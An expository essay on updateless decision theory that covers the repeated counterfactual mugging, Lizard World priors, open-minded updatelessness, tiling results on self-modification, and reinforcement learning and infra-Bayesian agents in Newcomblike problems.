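In the 2026 essay that introduces his two calibration conditions, Demski applies the idea to any partition of the possible worlds into groups. The partition represents what the agent is unsure whether to care about, and the agent's policy must be Pareto-optimal across the groups. If all the worlds are in one group, this is ordinary UDT. The finer the partition, the more the agent behaves like one that updates.

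In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that puts heads and tails in the same group gains $4,950 on average by paying, so it pays. If the agent puts them in separate groups, paying gains $10,000 for the heads group and loses $100 for the tails group. Paying and refusing are both Pareto-optimal, since each is better for one group. But the fallback is to refuse, and any other agreement would make the tails group worse off, so the agent keeps its $100. It can say that it wants money in the world it is actually in, and that it learned from the coin which world that is.

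The same partition gives a different answer in the symmetric variant, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. With CDT as the fallback, both groups get nothing if the agent refuses and $9,900 each if it pays, so it pays. The agent can accept this deal, which makes it richer however the coin lands but which a CDT agent would refuse, and still turn down Nesov's original offer.

Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this picture and isn't certain of the details. He gives no rule for drawing the partition, and the two descriptions of the mugged agent show how hard one would be to find. Whether the agent pays depends on whether it treats the coin as determining what it cares about.

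## Being asked to pay every week on the same coin

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 only once. In 2024 Abram Demski described a version in which Omega keeps coming back. A week after the agent first pays, Omega returns, says it is still relying on the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. In the third week the agent asks how long this will go on, and Omega says forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week, provided it predicted that the agent would pay that week on tails.

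The first payment was worth $4,950 on average under the agent's prior, and so is every later one, because an updateless agent keeps giving heads and tails equal weight:

| Time spent paying | Paid if tails | Received if heads | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 1 year | $5,200 | $520,000 | $257,400 |
| 10 years | $52,000 | $5,200,000 | $2,574,000 |
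| 50 years | $260,000 | $26,000,000 | $12,870,000 |

Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and that each dollar is worth the same to it, however much money it has. The agent also discounts later payments, so that an endless series has a finite total. Paying for a while and then stopping is worth more than never paying but less than paying forever, so UDT pays forever. In the tails world, the agent loses $100 every week and never receives anything.

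If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always paid would lose money over a year only if all 52 tosses landed tails, a chance of about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. Otherwise it would come out ahead, usually by about a quarter of a million dollars. An average taken before the toss seems a sensible guide partly because people who face many tosses do end up near it. With a single coin, an agent on the losing side falls further below the average every week.

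Several of Demski's commenters were happy to keep paying. One compared the game to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another saw no difference between repeating the mugging and raising the stakes. Under UDT, they are right. Demski came to think his story persuades only people who already share his unease.

### Paying for an impossible world

Demski also replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. Suppose the agent can't yet compute the digit and gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Omega announces that the digit is 1, the value for which the agent has to pay. The sums are the same as before, but here the world that would have rewarded the agent is mathematically impossible. An agent that is updateless about mathematics keeps paying even after it has calculated the digit itself.

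One commenter would pay in every coin version but leaned towards never paying for a digit, because a different digit would conflict with other things we know. Another suggested that an agent that would have worked out the digit by day 1,000 might stop paying on day 1,001, because it would have refused an offer that Omega first made that day. The second commenter added that Omega complicates this argument by revealing the digit at the start.

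A reviewer of Demski's essay favoured the compromise suggested for commitment races, in which the agent updates only on calculations. Such an agent pays for the coin forever but stops paying for the digit. The reviewer also thought that no agent can be perfectly updateless and still learn, because learning means eventually disregarding the worlds that its evidence has ruled out.

### What a policy can learn

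A Bayesian learner starts with many hypotheses and acts on its updated probabilities. If one hypothesis is true and makes different predictions from its rivals, the learner will usually become more confident in it as evidence comes in, and will come to act in ways that suit the actual world. A UDT agent judges every policy by its original probabilities, so it does well on average across the worlds in its prior but may never do well in the actual one.

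Yet an updateless agent can respond to what it learns, as it did with the urn in Wei Dai's example. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows how much it can respond, using a mugging with a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely beforehand, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega asks for $10 if the agent loses that toss, and gives the agent $100 if it wins and would have paid after losing.

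If Omega considers only how the agent would respond after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the coin's bias and refuse if the chance of a losing toss is above 10/11. After nine practice tosses that all go against it, the agent puts that chance at exactly 10/11, and after ten it refuses. If Omega instead considers how the agent would respond to every series of practice tosses it might have seen, and pays out with the overall probability that the agent would hand over the $10, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the practice tosses show.

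The agent's prior is the same in both cases. In the first, it uses the evidence as an ordinary learner would, because Omega does too. For a policy π and a set of possible observations o,

E(U | π) = Σ P(o | π) · E(U | π, o)

If changing the response to one observation affects only that observation's term in the sum, the agent will respond as if it had updated. But in the weekly mugging, refusing to pay on tails adds $100 to the tails term and removes $10,000 from the heads term.

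An updateless agent can therefore learn facts and act on them, but it can't stop caring about a world that its evidence has ruled out. This matters whenever, according to its prior, somebody in that world is reacting to what it does in this one.

### Lizard World

Demski's other example shows how easily a prior can contain someone like this. Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives it even odds of waking up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents that update, and they reward any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent wakes up on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay, and it will keep refusing however long it lives on Earth without seeing a lizard. The usual claim that UDT pays Omega assumes that the prior contains nothing like this.

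Ruling the lizards out in advance is difficult because an agent needs a broad prior to learn. One standard choice, the Solomonoff prior, gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those generated by shorter programs, so it includes many strange worlds. Even if Lizard World had a probability of only one in a million, the lizards could control the agent's answer to Omega by offering a reward worth about $5 billion.

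A commenter objected that agents that update have the same problem. An ordinary Bayesian might give high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so might never eat one. Demski agreed that this is a real problem, but said that UDT has it too, in addition to the lizard problem, which is harder to deal with. The apple-hating god is at least a hypothesis about the Bayesian's own future, so evidence can count against it. No amount of evidence that the agent is on Earth will reduce the weight that UDT gives to Lizard World.

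Another commenter expected strange worlds to cancel out, since for every world that rewards a behaviour there may be one that punishes it. But they would have to cancel almost exactly. If lizards offering $1 billion for refusal have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and rivals offering $1 billion for payment have a probability of 0.9 in 10,000, the difference is still worth $10,000 on average, so the agent refuses. Demski conceded that he had overstated how common the problem is. He still expects an agent with a broad prior to face many situations in which imaginary alternatives influence it more than anything it knows about its own world.

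Limited computing power may offer some protection. One commenter suggested that an agent should spend its effort on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse than Lizard World, and that lizards with similar limits would have little reason to study Earth. That may be good practical advice, but it stops protecting an agent that starts thinking about the lizards.

### How far back the prior lies

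Even a sensible prior has to be taken from some moment, and people who work on updatelessness disagree about which one. Cole Wyeth reports this in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), after a week of discussions with them at a conference. The strictest answer is the earliest possible moment, even before the agent existed, because whoever created the agent may have examined its code first. A prior from that moment would include only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth doubts that any prior is safe for this purpose unless it already amounts to near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

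A milder answer is to start from the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth then asks why the agent shouldn't just make its commitments at that time, and answers that it can't think them all through at once. It discovers only later which commitments would have been valuable, so it has to honour them retroactively. He concludes that UDT is, perhaps secretly, a theory for agents with limited computing power.

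Such agents are also uncertain about mathematics, and Wyeth's strongest complaint is that a single early mathematical mistake could tie an agent to a foolish strategy for good, because UDT relies on early mathematical beliefs. For example, suppose an agent hastily assigns a 99% chance to a digit of π being 0. Omega offers $1 a week if the digit is 0, provided the agent would pay $10 a week if it is 1. Under the hasty prior, this deal is worth 89 cents a week. Under even odds, it would lose $4.50 a week on average. The digit turns out to be 1, and the agent pays $520 a year for as long as Omega keeps asking.

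Most mathematical mistakes needn't have this effect. An agent that once trusted a faulty formula for the strength of bridges can have the policy "if you find an error in the formula, rebuild the bridges". It will ignore the correction only if it believes that someone rewards it elsewhere for doing so. But a hasty prior can be wrong about that too, and then the agent may keep ignoring the correction to earn rewards from a predictor that never existed.

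Wyeth concedes that someone might construct a prior under which almost every commitment looks bad until the agent has become clever, and says he would be interested to see one.

### Committing as one goes

Wyeth's own suggestion is to start with EDT and let the agent commit itself to policies in stages, using everything it knows at each stage to choose them. Whatever results is nicknamed "Son of EDT", by analogy with the "Son of CDT" that a self-rewriting causal agent would become.

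In the weekly mugging, such an agent's behaviour depends on when it hears about the game. If Omega explains the rules after the toss, the agent never pays, because it already knows that the coin landed tails. If it hears about the game beforehand, it commits to paying every week, because at that point the commitment is worth $4,950 a week to it. If the coin then lands tails, it loses as much as an updateless agent would. Wyeth's proposal therefore limits the endless payments to games that the agent knew about in advance and judged with the knowledge it had then, which he thinks is all one can reasonably ask.

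The gain is larger for mathematics. An agent that has already computed a digit of π won't commit to paying for the sake of a case in which that digit is different, and each new commitment can use all the mathematics the agent has done. Wyeth hopes that the agent would also have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to modify itself.

He admits that the scheme feels "highly heuristic and ramshackle". An agent that can rewrite itself freely may do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and it would then have the same problem as UDT. He thinks this is a reason not to let a new agent modify itself, rather than a fault in EDT. But an EDT agent also tends to replace its own decision theory, so it might modify itself in ever stranger ways and end up with a policy nobody can understand.

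### Thinking of something new

Sometimes a prior goes wrong because the agent never thought of a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent ignores the possibility and keeps to its plan. The plan may then give it no instructions, for instance if it has just discovered a rule against the move it had planned.

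An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had when it became updateless, if it had been aware then of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior, among the policies consistent with what it has already done.

Macé and colleagues' example is a game of chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She assumes that the predictor will make the best reply to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever happens and expects it to swerve. Instead, the predictor goes straight. She then realizes for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight no matter what she does. If she should have given such predictors a probability of p, then always going straight was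 worth −10p and giving way to a predictor that goes straight was worth −1. She swerves if p is above 10%.

Alice still doesn't update on what she has seen. If she did, she would swerve at once, because the predictor is already going straight and a crash would lose her 10. But if she decides that p should have been 5%, she keeps going and crashes.

Suppose she settles on p = 50%. Her options then compare as follows:

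| | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed-minded: always goes straight | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| open-minded: swerves once she thinks of crazy predictors | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first column shows the downside of open-mindedness. A normal predictor can foresee that if it goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight. Macé and colleagues consider a variant that prevents this, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit the agent. They reject the variant because it gives Alice an average payoff of −5 under her own revised prior.

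### Who decides what the agent thinks of

A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that in the game of chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice thinks her model might be wrong, the commenter argued, she can include a general hypothesis that something she hasn't thought of is true, and commit more cautiously from the start. The reply was that this might prevent some bad commitments, but Alice would still have to decide what to do once she thought of the specific hypothesis.

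Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described the race to commit, worried that it would start again. If agents revise their priors whenever something surprises them, each has a reason to do something outlandish so that the others take it into account and give way. A blackmailer could threaten an open-minded agent and count on its awareness growing just enough to make it pay. The reply was that an agent aware of such opponents from the start would have wanted to give way too, and that others can gain by making it aware of something only if it would have wanted to know that beforehand. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a reconstructed prior would be harder to manipulate than updated beliefs, but he wanted to see how much of the problem this solves.

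He also doubted that people can cleanly remove the evidence from their beliefs and leave only the prior. This is especially doubtful in mathematics, where someone who first thinks of a conjecture on the day she proves it can hardly say what probability she should have given it the day before. The reply conceded that nobody knows how to set such priors, but pointed out that every theory that relies on them has the same problem.

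Philosophers have tried to find rules for these revisions. According to "reverse Bayesianism", an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If it thought A twice as likely as B, it should still think so. But this rule doesn't directly limit the probability of the new possibility, and Alice's choice depends on whether that probability is above or below 10%. Critics also point out that a new possibility can be a reason to change the old ratios.

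Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, takes the standard arguments for how to respond to new evidence and applies them to new possibilities. The arguments all support the same rules for evidence, but they support several different rules for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains us much less in the second case. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate new possibilities. If so, Alice may not need a new way to revise her beliefs, but she would still need a probability for crazy predictors.

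### The weekly coin with an open mind

None of this stops the agent from paying Omega. In the second week the agent may realise for the first time that Omega could keep asking for money on the same toss. It revises its prior to include such games, but the coin in them is still fair, so it goes on paying. It always knew that the coin might land tails, so learning that it did gives the agent no new possibility to add to its prior.

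The agent might also wonder whether it is dealing with a trickster who asks everyone for $100 a week and never rewards anybody. If the prior probability of a trickster is q, paying is worth 4,950(1 − q) − 100q dollars a week, which is positive unless q is above 98%. An agent that updated would grow more suspicious with every visit, but an open-minded agent uses the probability it should have given the trickster before the first visit.

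Demski wants to allow more revision than this. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and that the open-minded approach changes some probabilities without fully updating. In 2024 he argued that an agent can be unsure which prior is right and should learn about this.

Demski imagines people designing an AI that will use UDT with the human prior. They have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to find out which is correct. A policy that looks best under an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic under the correct one, so the designers want the AI to drop the wrong candidate once it knows which one is wrong. Demski thinks people are in the same position as the AI, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

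A commenter saw no need for updating here. In the commenter's example, one envelope contains $100, another brings a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An ordinary updateless agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope, or opens neither if it has no time. Demski agreed that UDT handles such cases well. He worries about hypotheses under which what happens in one world depends on what the agent does in others, like the values he calls nosy neighbours. A broad prior will include some of these, and he sees no way to exclude them all without learning.

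He also offers a rule he calls Eventual Learning. Let Pₙ be the agent's beliefs after updating on everything it observed up to week n. In week t, the agent chooses the policy that looks best under P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. Suppose the lag is one year. The agent pays Omega $5,200 over 52 weeks and then refuses, because its year-old beliefs now include the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would never stop paying, because its year-old beliefs would never include that week's toss. Likewise, a year after the agent in Lizard World woke up on Earth, the lizards would no longer be a reason for it to refuse.

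Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and the rule leaves the length of the lag open. A commenter thought no update can be safe in general, because someone might punish an agent for updating on which beliefs it endorses, and an agent can't tell in advance which updates will be punished. The commenter would rather study which traps our environment is likely to contain. Demski is willing to assume that such punishments won't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption fails. He also thinks an agent can get some of the benefits of both approaches by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times.

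Bargaining between the heads world and the tails world might settle that number. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. Demski has it maximise the product of its final wealth in the two worlds:

| Payments | Wealth if tails | Wealth if heads | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
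| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas UDT would pay all five times. This result depends on assuming that both worlds get nothing if they can't agree. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski wrote because the 2024 essay lacked a concrete proposal, uses refusing to pay as the fallback instead, so the tails world keeps its $500 and the agent never pays.

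### Would the agent want to change?

Every rule that lets the agent stop paying lowers its expected winnings. Before the toss, an agent with a one-year lag can see that it will stop after 52 weeks and that this loses it an expected $4,950 for each later week. It would gain by rewriting itself to pay forever. Defenders of UDT say that an updateless agent never has such a reason to change. As of 2024, Demski knew of no proof of this.

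In 2025 Demski and colleagues published what they describe as sketches of one. They say that an agent's properties tile if the agent is not motivated to change them over time, by analogy with a tile pattern that repeats across a floor. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

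The first theorem concerns UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy then produces the same behaviour without self-modification and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because it doesn't require one version of the agent to trust another. But a real agent can't work out its whole policy in advance, so it must trust later choices that it can't yet predict.

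UDT1, the older version that chooses one response at a time, is closer to this. A second theorem covers it by assuming that the actions of any policy at least as good as the agent's own will also look at least as good one by one. Demski and colleagues regard this as too close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their third theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and it can't force further modifications.
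- Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as performing the harmless twin when the agent would have given that response anyway.
- The agent values a later choice made by the best-looking rule at least as highly as if it already knew the best combination of present and later actions.
- The later action that looks best on its own is also the best in combination with the agent's best present action.
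- The agent knows that it will choose by UDT1's rule, though not which action it will choose.

The proof starts from the second assumption, that a self-modification is worth the same as its harmless twin together with the later response that the modification would force. That pair can't be better than the best pair of present and later actions. By the remaining assumptions, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it takes its best ordinary action now and leaves the later choice to its later self, so it has no reason to force that choice by modifying itself.

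Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption very strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A commenter on Demski's earlier essay had already questioned the idea behind the second assumption. The commenter argued that a person who programs an AI today makes a decision similar to those of other humans and evolved creatures, while the AI's own decision a thousand years later may resemble those of other superintelligences. If the agent cares about what its choices indicate about others, forcing an action now and choosing it later can have different values. Demski replied that any such proof must assume in some form that the world responds to what an agent does and not to how it reaches its decision. The commenter thought this was a big assumption to make in practice.

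Even if all their assumptions hold, the theorems don't help the agent that Omega visits every week, because they measure value by the agent's prior and don't require that prior to be accurate. An agent that follows UDT1.1 and expects to gain from paying forever won't want to change how it decides, and neither will an agent that serves lizards it wrongly believes exist. Tiling shows that an agent would keep its way of deciding, which is useful if that way is already good.

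Macé and colleagues don't settle when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded, but they suggest that it would have to expect at least one of three things: that open-mindedness takes more computation, that it might lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't now endorse, or that others will treat a closed-minded agent differently. For instance, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

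Demski and colleagues have only conjectures for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. They call such an agent's prior "terrible", because a logical inductor can start with almost any beliefs. They would like the agent to treat calculations as it treats the practice tosses, acting as if it had updated whenever that helps it. To choose a policy, the agent would have to consider every belief state it might later reach. But at any given time an inductor assigns probabilities to only a limited set of sentences, and a full description of one of its own belief states is longer than any of those sentences. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat deals with this size problem, but several other problems remain.

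Later work has tried to weaken the chess-like assumption. In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned and unreviewed notes, the agent may misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. If the other assumptions hold, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε, and the average error shrinks towards zero as it learns. In return, the notes require either that the agent's choices in different situations meet a condition on how they relate to one another, or that the agent keep trying every combination of actions, less and less often but without ever stopping, which is impossible for an agent that chooses only once.

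## A cautious self-driving car that other drivers have learned to exploit

A self-driving car meets other traffic thousands of times, so it can learn how to drive by trial and error. Suppose its designers have it choose a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and its journeys take slightly longer. The designers conclude that careful driving is better and sell thousands of careful cars.

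Other drivers soon learn that these cars give way. They cut in front of them and ignore their right of way, so journeys take much longer than they did in the trial, and some of the gain in safety disappears. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give this example and cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars. The trial measured only the direct payoff of each driving style. It missed the payoff that comes through other drivers' predictions, because their expectations of the car didn't change during the trial.

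### When rewards depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. Researchers usually model its environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process by letting those probabilities also depend on the agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The next state s′ follows a distribution T(s, a, π) and the reward follows R(s, a, s′, π), where s is the current state and a is the action. Other people in the environment may respond to π in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that they choose their best response.

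The simplest such process has a single state. Bell and colleagues use one to represent Newcomb's problem, and they point out that it also works as a simple model of the car. Let p be the probability that the car holds its ground, and suppose that other drivers give way to it with the same probability. The car earns 10 when they give way, plus 5 whenever it yields. Holding its ground is then worth 10p on average and yielding is worth 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole is worth

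p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| How often the car holds its ground | Holding its ground earns | Yielding earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| always | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, the car earns 5 more by yielding than by holding its ground. But a car that always yields earns only 5, compared with 10 for a car that never yields.

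In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself. If 99% of the agents who take one box find it full, an ordinary learner soon notices that one-boxing pays better. Here the predictor knows p but can't predict the agent's random choice. On any given day, the box is equally likely to be full whether the agent takes one box or both, so the learner's experiments don't reveal the connection between p and the box's contents.

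### What a learner settles on

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from each action in each state. One common method, Q-learning, adjusts the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, α sets how quickly the estimate changes, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

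Suppose such a learner drives the car and starts by holding its ground half the time. It finds that yielding earns 10 on average and holding its ground earns 5, so it yields more often. Other drivers then give way less, which lowers both averages by the same amount. Yielding still earns 5 more, so the learner keeps shifting toward it until the car always yields and earns 5.

This reflects a general theorem by Bell and colleagues. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the actions with the highest estimates. If its policy converges, the policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative when the environment is responding to that policy. If another action were better, the learner would eventually estimate it to be better and switch to it. One-boxing fails this test because an agent that everyone expects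 to one-box would gain 5 by taking both boxes.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the probabilities vary continuously with the policy, but it can earn far less than the best policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The first action earns 1 − 100(p − ½)², and the second always earns 1 less. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action, and it earns −24.

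There may also be several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. "Always B" is ratifiable because an agent that switched to A alone would get nothing, so a learner can get stuck on that policy.

A learner that stops exploring early must meet a weaker condition, which compares only the actions it still takes. Any policy that always takes the same action meets it. Such a learner could one-box forever, but only because it stopped trying the alternative at a lucky moment.

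### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, an old puzzle in decision theory, Death will come for you tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and you must choose which city to be in. Bell and colleagues suppose that Death knows your policy and picks each city with the same probability as you do. If escaping is worth 10 and dying 0, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy.

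A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't follow this policy. While it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there too, so Aleppo begins to look better. The learner switches to Aleppo, Death follows, and the learner switches back. If it picks its favoured city 99% of the time, it averages only about 0.2.

Other learners choose more randomly, picking an action more often the better it looks. A setting called the temperature controls how random they are, and it falls over time. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues simulated at least 20,000 runs for each cooling rate and found that these learners reliably reach the best policy if the temperature falls slowly enough.

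But slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy mixes them evenly. Learners that come close to this policy tend to move away from it, and they proved that learners of this kind almost surely never settle on it.

Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. An agent that always plays rock draws every game and scores 0, the best possible average. But a learner that plays rock finds that paper would win, so it switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In five simulated runs, the switches came further apart over time but did not stop. Bell and colleagues have not proved that the switching would continue forever.

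These 2021 results cover simple value-based learners, and Bell and colleagues left open how other kinds of learner would behave. They expect most real environments to depend only partly on the agent's policy.

### Credit for the whole episode

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, attributes updateful behaviour to the way these learners assign credit. They credit each choice only with the rewards that follow it. Casper argues that a learner would acquire a form of updateless behaviour if it credited each choice with the reward of the whole episode, including rewards received before the choice.

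Suppose a predictor gives the agent $10 at the start of an episode if it expects the agent to hand back $1 at the end. Here is what a learner would record for the final choice:

| How the learner assigns credit | Hand back $1 | Keep the $1 |
|---|---|---|
| later rewards only | −$1 | $0 |
| whole episode, if the predictor foresees the act | $9 | $0 |
| whole episode, if the predictor knows only the probability p of paying | 10p − 1 dollars | 10p dollars |

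Crediting an action with the whole episode's reward works in the second row, because agents that are about to pay have received the $10 and the others haven't. It makes no difference in the third row, where the early reward is equally likely whatever the agent does later, so keeping the dollar still looks $1 better.

A learner can solve this by judging policies instead of choices. It keeps p fixed for many episodes, records an average reward of 9p dollars, then tries other values of p and finds that always paying is best. Bell and colleagues say that methods that learn to estimate expected reward as a function of the whole policy avoid, in principle, the failures they describe, but that it remains to be seen how practical these methods are.

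Casper's remedy doesn't work in the counterfactual mugging either, even if Omega tosses a new coin every time. The $100 payment and the $10,000 reward never occur in the same episode. On tails, the learner records −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, and on heads it makes no choice that could be credited with the reward. A learner that compared policies over many tosses would find that paying averages $4,950 per toss.

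### Rewards the agent never sees

If Omega keeps coming back on the same toss, an agent can't compare policies by trying them. An agent on the tails side could pay for a year and refuse for a year, and it would learn only that refusing saves $5,200. It never observes the branch in which the coin landed heads, so it can't tell from experience whether Omega is honest or a trickster who never rewards anybody. The $10,000 can influence the agent only through its beliefs about the heads branch.

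Vanessa Kosoy thinks that a decision theory should rely only on beliefs that an agent could learn. CDT and UDT rely on information that is simply stipulated in thought experiments. For example, "Omega can predict you" describes the situation from the outside, but the agent has only its record of what it did and what it then observed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy therefore imagines the agent facing the same problem many times. She asks what model of the problem the agent would learn, and how it would act on that model.

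Ordinary Bayesian learning has trouble when the environment contains a predictor of the agent, because its guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Such an environment must be at least complex enough to work out what the agent will do. But the agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. An exact hypothesis about the agent's own behaviour would also fail if the agent could read the prediction and do the opposite.

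### Planning for the worst prediction

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the haggling agents described earlier. In this theory, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, an agent watching an endless string of bits might consider the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which that is true, whatever the odd-numbered bits do. An ordinary Bayesian would average these distributions into one, and would then have definite expectations about the odd-numbered bits, which could be badly wrong.

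For each hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian agent scores a policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. It then averages these scores, weighted by its prior over hypotheses, and picks the policy with the highest average.

To represent a predictor, the agent can use a hypothesis that leaves the prediction completely open but treats a false prediction as impossible. Kosoy first did this by supposing that the agent receives infinite utility if a prediction turns out to be false. This sounds absurd, but a good predictor never makes a false prediction, so nothing the agent observes will conflict with it. And since the agent plans for the worst case, infinite utility never affects its decision. In Newcomb's problem, the policies compare as follows:

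| Policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | impossible | $1,000,000 |
| take both boxes | impossible | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which expresses more directly that a false prediction can't happen. The reasoning resembles Soares's view that decisions make bad outcomes inconsistent, but here it comes from a model that an agent could learn.

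An infra-Bayesian agent also updates on what it observes, but it doesn't discard the branches it has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that the agent stores the expected value of those branches as a constant and adds it to later calculations. In the mugging, the tails branch keeps its original weight of one half. If Omega predicted payment, the heads branch contributes a constant of $5,000, so paying is worth

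½ · (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950

If Omega predicted refusal, the constant is zero and refusing is worth $0. Any other combination would make the prediction false. So the agent pays after seeing tails, as UDT recommends, even though it has updated.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* avoids infinite utilities by measuring losses from 0 to 1. Winning $10,000 counts as a loss of 0, losing $100 counts as 1, and getting nothing counts as about 0.99. A false prediction removes some of the probability, and the missing part adds no loss. Paying Omega has an expected loss of 0.5 if Omega predicted it and about 0.495 if Omega wrongly predicted refusal, so its worst-case loss is 0.5. Refusing has a worst-case loss of about 0.99, so the agent pays.

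Over many episodes, the margin stops mattering. Each time Omega wrongly expects a refusal, the coin has a 50% chance of landing tails, in which case the agent pays and exposes the mistake. After ten such episodes, less than a thousandth of the original probability is left. In the same framework, the agent also refuses to pay in a version of the evidential blackmail problem.

### Predictions that nobody tests

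This method works only for problems that meet a condition Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation with probability zero. If a patient agent repeatedly faces such a problem and does nearly as well as possible under its model, it will also do nearly as well as possible in the actual problem.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the condition. Suppose an agent would take only the large box if it saw the million, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both. The predictor leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees the million and never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. The agent can't rule this out. In the worst case, it finds the large box empty whatever it would have done with a full one, so it has no reason to adopt a policy of leaving the thousand behind.

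Now suppose the predictor considers how the agent would respond to finding the large box empty, and leaves it empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes. If the predictor wrongly expects this of an agent that would take only the large box, the agent finds that box empty, takes it alone, and falsifies the prediction. So an agent with this policy can count on finding the million. It can even take both boxes when the large one is full, because the prediction was only about what it would do if that box were empty.

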